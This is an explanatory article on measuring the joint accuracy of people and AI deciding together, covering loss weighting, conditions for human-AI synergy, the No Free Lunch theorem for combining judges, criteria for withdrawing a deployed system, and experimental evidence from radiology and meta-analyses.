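# Measuring the joint accuracy of people and AI, and deciding when to withdraw a deployed system

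## Hybrid decision systems, joint accuracy and withdrawal

A hybrid decision system consists of a person, an AI system, and the procedure by which they together produce one decision. A radiologist who reads a scan with a diagnostic model's output on the screen is part of such a system, as is a caseworker who sees a risk score before opening a file. The procedure is part of the definition because changing it can change the results even when the person and the software stay the same. For example, a doctor may reach a different decision if she sees the model's diagnosis before writing down her own.

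The joint accuracy of a hybrid decision system is the share of its final decisions that are correct. Organisations need this figure before they introduce an AI system, to judge whether it will help, and afterwards, because cases, software and working habits change. If joint accuracy is too low, the organisation or a regulator may have to withdraw the system.

### Who decides what

The most common way to combine predictive AI with human experts is for the AI to advise and a person to decide (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026). The paper traces the main weakness of this arrangement to the person deciding after the AI's output appears, which leaves that person solely responsible for telling good advice from bad. A final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation is called an override. In one variant, the person and the AI judge the case independently before anyone compares their answers, so the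 AI cannot influence the person's first judgment.

The AI can also sort the cases. A model may abstain when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction, and *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) uses the term algorithmic triage for systems that pass those rejected cases to a person. Either the model or the person then decides each case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish this delegation from arrangements that combine two judgments on the same case. The difference affects measurement because under triage the person sees a selected and probably harder set of cases, so their error rate is a poor guide to how they would do on the full stream, and nobody sees the mistakes the AI makes on the cases it keeps.

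In more automated settings, the AI decides and a person can overrule it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) lists this supervisory role alongside the advisory one, and adds an arrangement in which the AI counts as a peer and a rule, such as "take the more confident answer", settles disagreements. Supervisors and advised decision-makers formally have the same power, since both can reject the AI's output. But the AI's decision stands if a supervisor does nothing, whereas an advised person has to act for there to be a decision. A hurried caseworker who accepts every recommendation with one click has in effect moved from the advisory arrangement to the supervisory one.

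### Why testing the AI alone is not enough

Developers usually test a model on cases with known answers. The result is the AI-alone baseline, the accuracy the AI would have if its outputs were the final decisions. In a hybrid system, the AI's outputs often aren't the final decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a computed risk assessment for a random subset of arrestees. The judge departed from its recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where it was provided, about a quarter. Testing the risk formula alone could not have shown whether those overrides made the court's decisions better or worse.

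A model can be far more accurate on its own than people are when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action. Three language models given the full scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

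The transcripts show how accuracy was lost. Users often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the users were lay people working from a script, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict what a hospital would see with a current system. The mechanism is more general, because information has to pass from the person to the AI and back, and a test that gives the AI the complete case skips both steps.

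A better model does not guarantee a better human-AI team, either. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising a model's accuracy could lower the team's performance, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues propose using cheap standalone tests for screening and reserving tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), similarly calls for assessing "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation".

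### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

Scoring a decision requires a correct answer to compare it with, called the ground truth. This can come from a later event, such as a biopsy, or from expert agreement. Bean and colleagues, for example, had three doctors revise each scenario until they agreed unanimously on the right course of action. Sometimes part of the ground truth is never observed. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how that arrestee would have behaved if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

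Ground truth also tends to become available only after the decision, since nobody would need the AI if the right answer were already known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that measures of team performance summarise a past record, and that a decision-maker cannot use them to determine whom to trust on the case at hand.

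An invented office with 1,000 cases to decide illustrates the other terms. Of these cases, 100 are truly positive, meaning that they call for action, and 900 are negative. In this example, the office eventually learns the ground truth for every case. A miss is a positive case that the office fails to flag, and a false alarm is a negative case that it flags. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of positive cases that the office flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. The table gives the results for three ways of deciding the same 1,000 cases.

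| | People alone | AI alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases caught, of 100 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Misses | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 890 | 940 | 916 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Loss, if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 290 | 195 | 192 |

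### Two baselines, two questions

The unassisted baseline is 89.0%, the accuracy of the same people deciding the same kind of case without the AI. The AI-alone baseline is 94.0%. Together, the people and the AI reach 91.6%, which is higher than the people alone but lower than the AI alone.

A hybrid system achieves augmentation if it does better than the people alone. It achieves synergy, which many researchers call complementarity, if it also does better than the AI alone. On accuracy, the office's system achieves augmentation but not synergy. A report that compared only the people with and without the AI would show an improvement of 2.6 percentage points but omit that the AI's unedited outputs would have scored higher than the hybrid system.

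The office's result is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI and found that the combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average, but did worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer analysis came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot test for synergy. The results also vary so much between experiments that the averages poorly predict the result in any particular office, which would have to measure its own.

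When a person and an AI together perform worse than the AI alone or the person alone, one possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Campagner and colleagues define eight patterns by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. They link automation bias to the pattern in which the person is right at first, the AI is wrong and the final decision is wrong. A wrong decision after wrong advice is therefore not enough to show the bias, because the person might have made the same mistake unaided. To tell the difference, evaluators need a record of the person's judgment from before they saw the advice.

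Automation bias cannot explain why the office's pair is less accurate than its AI. The AI alone would have raised 45 false alarms, and the pair raised 72. If the AI's outputs were the same in both conditions, people overrode the AI in at least 27 cases that it had correctly cleared. They may also be accepting bad advice, but the totals can't show whether they are.

### Accuracy and loss

Accuracy counts every mistake the same, so it gives odd results when positive cases are rare. If the office flagged nobody, it would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases. That 90.0% accuracy is higher than its staff's, but the office would miss every person who needed help.

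The remedy is to weight each error by how serious it is and add up the weights. The total is the loss. Suppose a miss has a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1. The loss is then 20 × 10 + 90 = 290 for the people alone, 15 × 10 + 45 = 195 for the AI alone, and 12 × 10 + 72 = 192 for the pair. The pair does best, though narrowly, even though it makes 24 more mistakes than the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity as the pair having a lower loss than either the people or the AI alone. With these weights, an office using their definition would report synergy, while an office counting correct decisions in the same data would report none.

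The ranking depends on the weights given to misses and false alarms. Compared with the AI alone, the pair makes 3 fewer misses and 27 more false alarms, so its loss is lower only if a miss is weighted more than nine times as heavily as a false alarm. At a ratio of 5, the loss is 132 for the pair and 120 for the AI. At a ratio of 20, it is 312 for the pair and 345 for the AI. The pair has a lower loss than the people alone at any ratio because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

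The ratio is a judgment about how bad it is to overlook a person in need compared with investigating someone needlessly, so no experiment can supply it. The office has to make that judgment openly, preferably before it sees which system scores better under the weights. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, so a figure from one office may not apply to another with a different caseload. If half of all cases were positive and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the pair and the AI would tie at 90.0% accuracy.

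### Restricting, suspending and withdrawing

An organisation can restrict, suspend or withdraw a faulty system. Restriction limits how the system is used, for example by confining it to the types of case where it performs well. Suspension takes it out of use temporarily while someone investigates or repairs a fault. Withdrawal takes it out of use permanently or until it has been redesigned. The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. An organisation may also plan to retire a system even if nothing has gone wrong. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft for device manufacturers, uses "sunsetting" for the orderly end of support for a product.

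Cases keep arriving after the AI stops, so another procedure, the fallback, has to take over the decisions. *Manage*, part of a playbook that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to update, covers both temporary and permanent removal and advises organisations to prepare backup systems in advance. In the invented office, the obvious fallback is for staff to decide alone, with a loss of 290 per 1,000 cases.

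Every working system has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all mitigations. The office's pair still misses 12 people in 1,000 cases when everyone does the job properly. Whether that is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, which NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST leaves it to each organisation and its regulators to set the level.

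An unmitigable risk is one that no available measure, short of stopping the system, can bring within tolerance in the time the harm allows. If a retrained model will be ready in six months and the harm is happening this week, the risk is unmitigable for now, even though engineers know how to fix it. NIST's playbook lists nearly the same situation as a reason to deactivate a system: an impending risk for which nobody can find or carry out a feasible mitigation in time.

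### What a withdrawal criterion needs

A usable withdrawal rule needs a quantity to measure and a threshold to compare it with, and "Withdraw the system if it becomes unsafe" has neither. The office could instead decide to stop using the AI if the pair's loss rises above 290, the loss of the fallback. Suppose that false alarms hold steady at 72 while misses climb. At 21 misses the loss is 282, and the pair is still worth keeping. At 22 it is 292, and the staff would do better by themselves. Joint accuracy at that point is 90.6%, still above the unassisted baseline of 89.0%, so an office that had based its rule on accuracy would keep using the AI.

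A sound criterion needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the fallback. Ferrario and colleagues note that a pair can outperform both of its members and still perform badly if both are poor. The limit should be set by what the people affected can reasonably be asked to bear. In its draft framework, IMDRF advises manufacturers to fix thresholds and trigger conditions in advance, such as a sustained decline in a safety-critical measure or a widening gap between groups of patients. It lists investigation, mitigation and model updates as responses to a crossed threshold, but not withdrawal, so an organisation that wants withdrawal to be a real possibility has to add it.

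The comparison can also go out of date. NIST considers a human baseline necessary for any AI that augments or replaces human work, but concedes that baselines are hard to standardise because people and AI perform tasks so differently. IMDRF's draft lists the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of over-reliance. The office's staff caught 80 of 100 positive cases before the AI arrived. After three years of deciding with its help, they might catch fewer on their own, and the 290 in the withdrawal rule would no longer match their unaided performance.

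## The theory of when people and AI together beat either alone

### A formula for joint accuracy

In the invented office, the AI alone is right in 940 of the 1,000 cases and wrong in 60. When the staff decide with its help, they keep 892 of its right answers and replace the other 48 with wrong ones. They also correct 24 of its wrong answers and accept the other 36. The final decisions are right in 892 + 24 = 916 cases, so the joint accuracy is 91.6%.

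The same calculation works for any hybrid system. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that stay right in the final decision, and s the share of its wrong answers that people correct. Joint accuracy J is then

J = a·r + (1 − a)·s

For the office, a is 0.94, r is 892/940, or about 0.949, and s is 24/60, or 0.40. The formula only tallies outcomes, so it holds whatever people's reasons for accepting or rejecting advice.

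The number of overrides is a poor guide to accuracy because accuracy depends on which recommendations a person overrides. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases. Someone who accepts seven of its recommendations and overrides three could get all ten decisions right if the overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but only four right if they fall on three of its correct answers.

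### Beating the AI

The pair beats the AI alone when J is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives

J − a = (1 − a)·s − a·(1 − r)

The first term on the right is the share of cases in which people correct the AI, and the second is the share in which they spoil a right answer. Corrections must therefore outnumber spoilt answers for the pair to beat the AI alone. In the office there are 24 corrections and 48 spoilt answers, so the pair gets 24 fewer cases right than the AI alone. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects the AI or spoils a right answer, so more than half of overrides must be right, compared with 24 of 72 in the office.

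This test is hard to pass when the AI is accurate. The office's AI gives nearly 16 right answers for every wrong one, so staff who change 5% of the right answers to wrong ones would have to correct 80% of the wrong ones to match the AI's accuracy. The office's staff and AI together narrowly pass if the test uses loss instead of accuracy, because the staff's overrides remove more loss from misses than they add from false alarms.

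Campagner and colleagues proved a general version for yes-or-no decisions. A pair achieves synergy if and only if the person corrects the AI's wrong answers in more cases than they override its right ones, and corrects their own wrong first judgments in more cases than they abandon right ones. They applied these conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged each case before seeing the AI's output. Three studies showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was already more accurate than the clinicians before they saw its output, which the researchers call a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

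Their counts fit a different explanation at least as well. In a study of knee scans, one of the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 238 of the 284 where they were wrong and the AI was right. They did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored it. A more accurate AI is also harder to beat, even if people behave the same way, because it leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule.

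### Beating the people alone

The other comparison is with the unassisted baseline, h. As long as people keep right answers more often than they correct wrong ones, J falls when the AI gets worse. Setting J equal to h and solving for a gives the AI accuracy at which the pair sinks to the level of the people alone:

a* = (h − s) / (r − s)

For the office this is (0.890 − 0.400) / (0.949 − 0.400), or about 89.3%. The AI would then be right in 893 of 1,000 cases. The staff would keep about 847 of those answers and correct about 43 of the 107 wrong ones, for a total of 890. If the AI got any worse, the staff would make fewer mistakes without it. For each percentage point of accuracy the AI loses, the pair's accuracy falls by only about 0.55 points, because the staff correct some of the additional errors.

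At 89.3%, the AI alone is still slightly more accurate than the staff alone. An office that waited until its AI was less accurate than its staff would therefore withdraw it too late. This threshold also treats all mistakes alike, so an office that cares more about misses has to apply the formula to positive and negative cases separately and weight the results.

Synergy is possible only if both conditions can hold at once. With r and s fixed, the pair beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below s / (s + 1 − r), which is 88.7% in the office. But the pair beats the people only if the AI's accuracy is above 89.3%. No AI accuracy satisfies both, so the office cannot get synergy on accuracy by changing the model while its staff handle advice as they do now. If the staff corrected half of the AI's errors instead of 40%, synergy would be possible with an AI between 86.9% and 90.7% accurate. The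 office's actual AI, at 94.0%, would still be too accurate for synergy.

So if people spoil a fixed share of right answers, a sufficiently accurate AI will always do better without them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a quite different model, in which full automation eventually outperforms collaboration as AI improves, unless people also get better at using it.

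### Why r and s may not stay fixed

The thresholds assume that r and s stay the same when the AI changes, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly accurate AI and too little on less accurate AI. If the office's staff noticed a decline and became warier, they would probably correct more errors, but they would also change more right answers to wrong ones, and the net effect could be worse final decisions. With an AI that is 89% accurate, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about eight to one, so a one-point fall in r cancels out an eight-point rise in s.

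The errors may also change in kind. Suppose a redesigned application form causes the AI to misread some cases. If the misreadings are obvious, the staff may catch nearly all of them. If they look like the AI's usual output, the staff may catch none. In that case the pair would fall to the unassisted baseline when the AI's accuracy fell to 91.3%, two points earlier than the formula predicts. An office can use a* to judge roughly how much deterioration it can tolerate, but it still has to remeasure J after any substantial change.

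### How shared errors limit a second judge

A person can improve on an AI's answers only when the AI is wrong and the person can tell. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases where only the person is right, and the risk as the share where only the AI is right. A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever at least one of them has it, would beat the more accurate of the two by the smaller of these shares.

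For the office, this ceiling depends on how many of the AI's 60 errors the staff would also have made. If there were no overlap, a perfect chooser would get all 1,000 cases right. If the errors were independent, the staff would share about 7 of the 60, and the chooser would get 993 right. If the staff would have made all 60, no way of choosing between the two answers could beat the AI's 940. The staff's accuracy (89.0%) and the AI's (94.0%) are the same in all three scenarios, so to find out which applies, the office would also need a record of people's prior judgments, as in a test for automation bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes access to these judgments a basic assumption, because they allow researchers to compare actual decisions with the best possible combination of human and AI judgments.

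Shi and colleagues measured how much people's errors overlap with a model's on 3,957 questions about AI safety tasks, such as spotting an unsafe plan. Groups of three crowd workers were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13%, and the maximum accuracy would have been about 87%. The extra overlap therefore removed around two fifths of the possible gain over Sonnet alone. Sonnet's errors still overlapped less with the people's than with those of a second model, Google's Gemini. The researchers picked tasks on which both people and models often fail, so the possible gain will be smaller in work where either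 is nearly perfect.

When a person and an AI use the same evidence, their errors overlap and the AI's advice is easy to misread. Amin and colleagues describe a doctor who counts a test result twice because they don't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes account of it, a mistake the paper calls correlation neglect. In their model, advice helps even these doctors if the overlap in information is small. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With a large overlap, the best arrangement is for either the doctor or the AI to decide alone. Better AI does not remove the problem if it learns from the same pool of sources, because the overlap stays about the same.

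### The No Free Lunch theorem

Reaching the ceiling requires knowing which judge to believe in each case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that choosing between the judges by how confident each one is cannot come with a guarantee, even if both assess their own confidence perfectly.

Peng and colleagues study two judges who each give a probability that a case is positive. The probabilities are calibrated, so exactly 90% of the cases to which a judge gives 0.9 are positive. A judge working alone says yes above 0.5 and no below it. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a single yes or no, and the score is the share of correct decisions. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate judge, whatever the cases are like, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that the only reliable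 rules are, in effect, those that always follow the same judge.

The theorem rules out averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote among several judges, and following whoever is more confident. The example below uses the construction in the proof to show how following whoever is more confident fails on 64 cases.

| Number of cases | Truth | Person's probability | AI's probability | Decision of the more confident |
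|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Negative | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Positive | 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 27 | Positive | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | Negative | 0.9 | 0.4 | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | Positive | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 27 | Positive | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |

Both judges are calibrated. For example, two of the five cases to which the person assigns a probability of 0.4 are positive, as are 27 of the thirty assigned 0.9. Alone, the person makes 5 mistakes: two missed positives in the second row and three false alarms in the fourth. The AI alone also makes 5. Following whichever judge is more confident produces 6 mistakes, more than either makes alone.

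The problem arises when one judge gives a probability of 0.4 and the other gives 0.9. The 0.9 is accurate across all thirty cases that receive it, but none of the three to which the other judge gives 0.4 is positive. Calibration describes each judge separately, so it doesn't show how often cases are positive when the two disagree.

The theorem holds mainly because this joint information is missing. If the office had records of both judgments and the truth, it would learn to say no whenever the two judgments were 0.4 and 0.9, and it would get all 64 cases right. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods for combining predictions rely either on such records or on judges whose errors are independent, and nobody can assume independence between a caseworker and an AI that have read the same file. The result also depends on the scoring. If the pair had to report a probability and the score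 was its squared error, averaging their two probabilities would never do worse than the worse judge.

According to the theorem, the only safe way to collaborate without records is for one judge to make every decision except those where a second is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the second judge may be right less than 95% of the time in the cases where the two disagree.

The theorem concerns guarantees across every conceivable set of cases, so it does not prove that synergy is rare or impossible. A rule that fails on a contrived set may work well in a particular office. The theorem also covers only rules based solely on the two probabilities, whereas a caseworker can go back to the file. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, had already given examples in which synergy is achievable and conditions that make it impossible.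 Peng and colleagues read that work as showing that synergy requires each judge to be better than the other on some identifiable part of the caseload.

In practice, however, joint records may not be enough, because knowing that two judges make different mistakes does not mean being able to tell which one is wrong in a particular case. Shi and colleagues used such records to fit rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better single judge.

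An organisation may also have some joint information without having all of it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who is estimating a quantity and wants to be sure that using the AI will reduce their average squared error. The person knows how reliable their own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, but is unsure how closely the AI follows the truth. With normally distributed errors, a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when

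γ < δ·N

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If N is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the covariance of the errors has to stay below 0.1.

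When the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, the guarantee holds for any AI with some minimum connection to the truth. When the errors go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation. They found positive correlations between human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The result covers only augmentation, the easier goal, so shared errors can prevent an organisation from being sure of achieving even that.

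### Should synergy be the standard?

If synergy is this hard to achieve, it matters whether a good hybrid system needs it. Ferrario and colleagues collect several objections to judging systems by synergy, besides the fact that it only describes past cases. Researchers lack a settled account of how people and AI produce synergy, so a failure doesn't show what to fix. A pair can also achieve synergy overall but do worse for some group of people than the AI or the staff would have done alone. And because synergy is a yes-or-no label, a tiny gain that takes hours of extra checking counts the same as a large gain that takes none.

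Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless defend synergy in a smaller role, as one piece of evidence that a decision process is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their version, the process includes the person, the AI and the procedure that joins them. A patient who can't check a diagnosis may still have good reason to accept it if the process behind it is reliable. A history of synergy is evidence of this because it suggests that either party alone would have done worse. Other evidence includes stable results after software updates, a task that measures the right thing, and an organisation that trains its staff and investigates errors.

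On this view, synergy is not necessary for a good system. If an AI never makes a mistake, a team that always follows it is perfectly reliable but cannot outperform it. A more realistic example is a forensic examiner who uses a speaker recognition tool to compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so combining them adds little, and every extra round of checking delays a court case. The laboratory can be highly reliable without much synergy. Synergy is also not sufficient, because a team can do better than either the person or the AI alone and still perform poorly.

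Ferrario and colleagues convert the effort of working together into the same units as loss, then subtract it from the reduction in loss. In the invented office, the pair's loss is 3 points lower per 1,000 cases than the AI's. If the staff spent six minutes on each case, they would work 100 hours for a benefit worth less than a third of one avoided miss. Most offices would probably decide that this benefit alone doesn't justify the time, though they might want a person to make the decisions for other reasons, such as accountability. Ferrario and colleagues let each institution set the exchange rate between loss and effort, and ask it to state and justify its choice.

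They also advise regulators against making synergy a legal requirement, because organisations would then optimise for a relative score and neglect the rest of the process. That advice fits the arithmetic above. The office could pass a synergy test on accuracy by switching to a worse AI, if its staff corrected half of the errors, but its decisions would then be less accurate than the present AI's. Failing the test is also a weak reason to withdraw the AI, because the office would fall back on its staff alone, who do worse than the staff and AI together.

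The defence is less helpful to an organisation that has to decide when to withdraw a system. Ferrario and colleagues list many kinds of evidence for reliability but give no general rule for weighing them, and they accept that the weights will differ between settings. So a manager who wanted to keep a disappointing system could cite its training programme and incident reports as evidence of reliability. The absolute limit in a withdrawal rule is therefore more important when synergy is not the standard.

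## Controlled experiments with sound and with failing AI

The formula for joint accuracy depends on two values that cannot be derived from theory: r, the share of the AI's right answers that stay right, and s, the share of its wrong answers that people correct. Researchers can measure both in a controlled experiment because they choose the cases and often the AI's answers. They can also make the AI fail on purpose, which would be hard to justify with real patients.

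### The average result from 2020 to 2023

The best-known summary of these experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues, is now partly out of date. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Its 370 effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in performance in standard deviations. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but statistical checks suggested that journals had favoured studies showing this kind of gain, so the true figure may be lower.

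The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and its interval included zero. Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more than the type of task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

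Cabrera and colleagues used two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

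The formula supports part of that explanation. The AI made the same number of errors in both tasks, so the difference in joint accuracy must come from what people did with its answers. In the review task, people spoilt right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, by four per 100. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they spoilt, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

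Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average. Nearly all the experiments used the advisory arrangement. Only three assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to establish whether that works better.

The average has not been stable over time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. That could reflect better AI, different tasks or chance. The later pooled analysis of generative AI again found a loss, so this does not look like the start of a steady trend towards synergy.

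### Whether people had a chance to learn

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026; preprint December 2025). In the typical study, people attended one session, had no practice trials, judged 30 cases (the median) and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants saw the correct answer after each case.

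Average synergy was 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without. Neither average was clearly different from zero, and the estimated difference of 0.34 had an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those conditions, synergy was −0.31 without feedback, a clear loss, and 0.30 with feedback, though the interval for that gain included zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against what turned out to be true.

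This is a plausible explanation for why explanations looked useless in the original analysis, but little evidence supports it. Only 24 effect sizes involve both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers may have given feedback more often in tasks where people could do well anyway. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can settle the question.

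Even if they are right, most organisations could not copy the laboratory condition, in which participants see the correct answer seconds after deciding. A caseworker may wait months for it, or never get it because of the selective labels problem. To help its staff learn when to trust the AI, an office would have to produce the feedback itself, for example by having someone re-examine old cases and send the results to whoever decided them.

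### Radiologists who gained little from an accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts combine an AI's prediction with their own judgment. They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients on an interface similar to the one they normally use. The radiologists saw the image alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They reported how likely each possible finding was. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

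To see how the AI changed a particular reading, the researchers needed the same radiologist to judge the same X-ray with and without it. One group waited at least two weeks between the two readings, so they would be unlikely to remember the image. Another group read each case first without the AI and then again with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their average performance. Their probabilities moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Their readings improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history did help, which means that the radiologists could use information that an AI-alone system would not have had.

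Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, an error the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image, and so double-counted the shared evidence, like the doctors in Amin and colleagues' model.

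The two errors can partly offset each other. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a certain shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 50%. If the AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, its report adds no information. A radiologist who counts the report as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 80%. One who also gives the AI only half its proper weight multiplies them by 2 (the square root of 4) instead and arrives at 67%.

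In this example, and more generally in the researchers' model, underweighting the AI partly makes up for double counting. In the model, double counting can make AI advice harmful, whereas underweighting alone can only make it less useful. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more, without also correcting the double counting, could therefore backfire. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, the best policy would send most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. If radiologists combined the information correctly, assistance would be the best choice for many more patients.

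People also underweight AI advice on tasks other than reading X-rays, and when the advice is a plain recommendation rather than a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports this automation neglect in an experiment where participants kept to their own first assessments although the AI was often more accurate.

Averages also hide differences between AI users. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists, turning their probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also tended to gain more. Both associations were modest, at 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points respectively per standard deviation. They don't show that training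 people to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI better.

The gap between the AI alone and the person and AI together has been even larger with language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one could not have closed that gap unless the doctors had used its answers more.

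### When the advice is wrong on purpose

An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that people don't reliably resist bad advice, even if they underweight good advice. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms while shown an AI's suggested category, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

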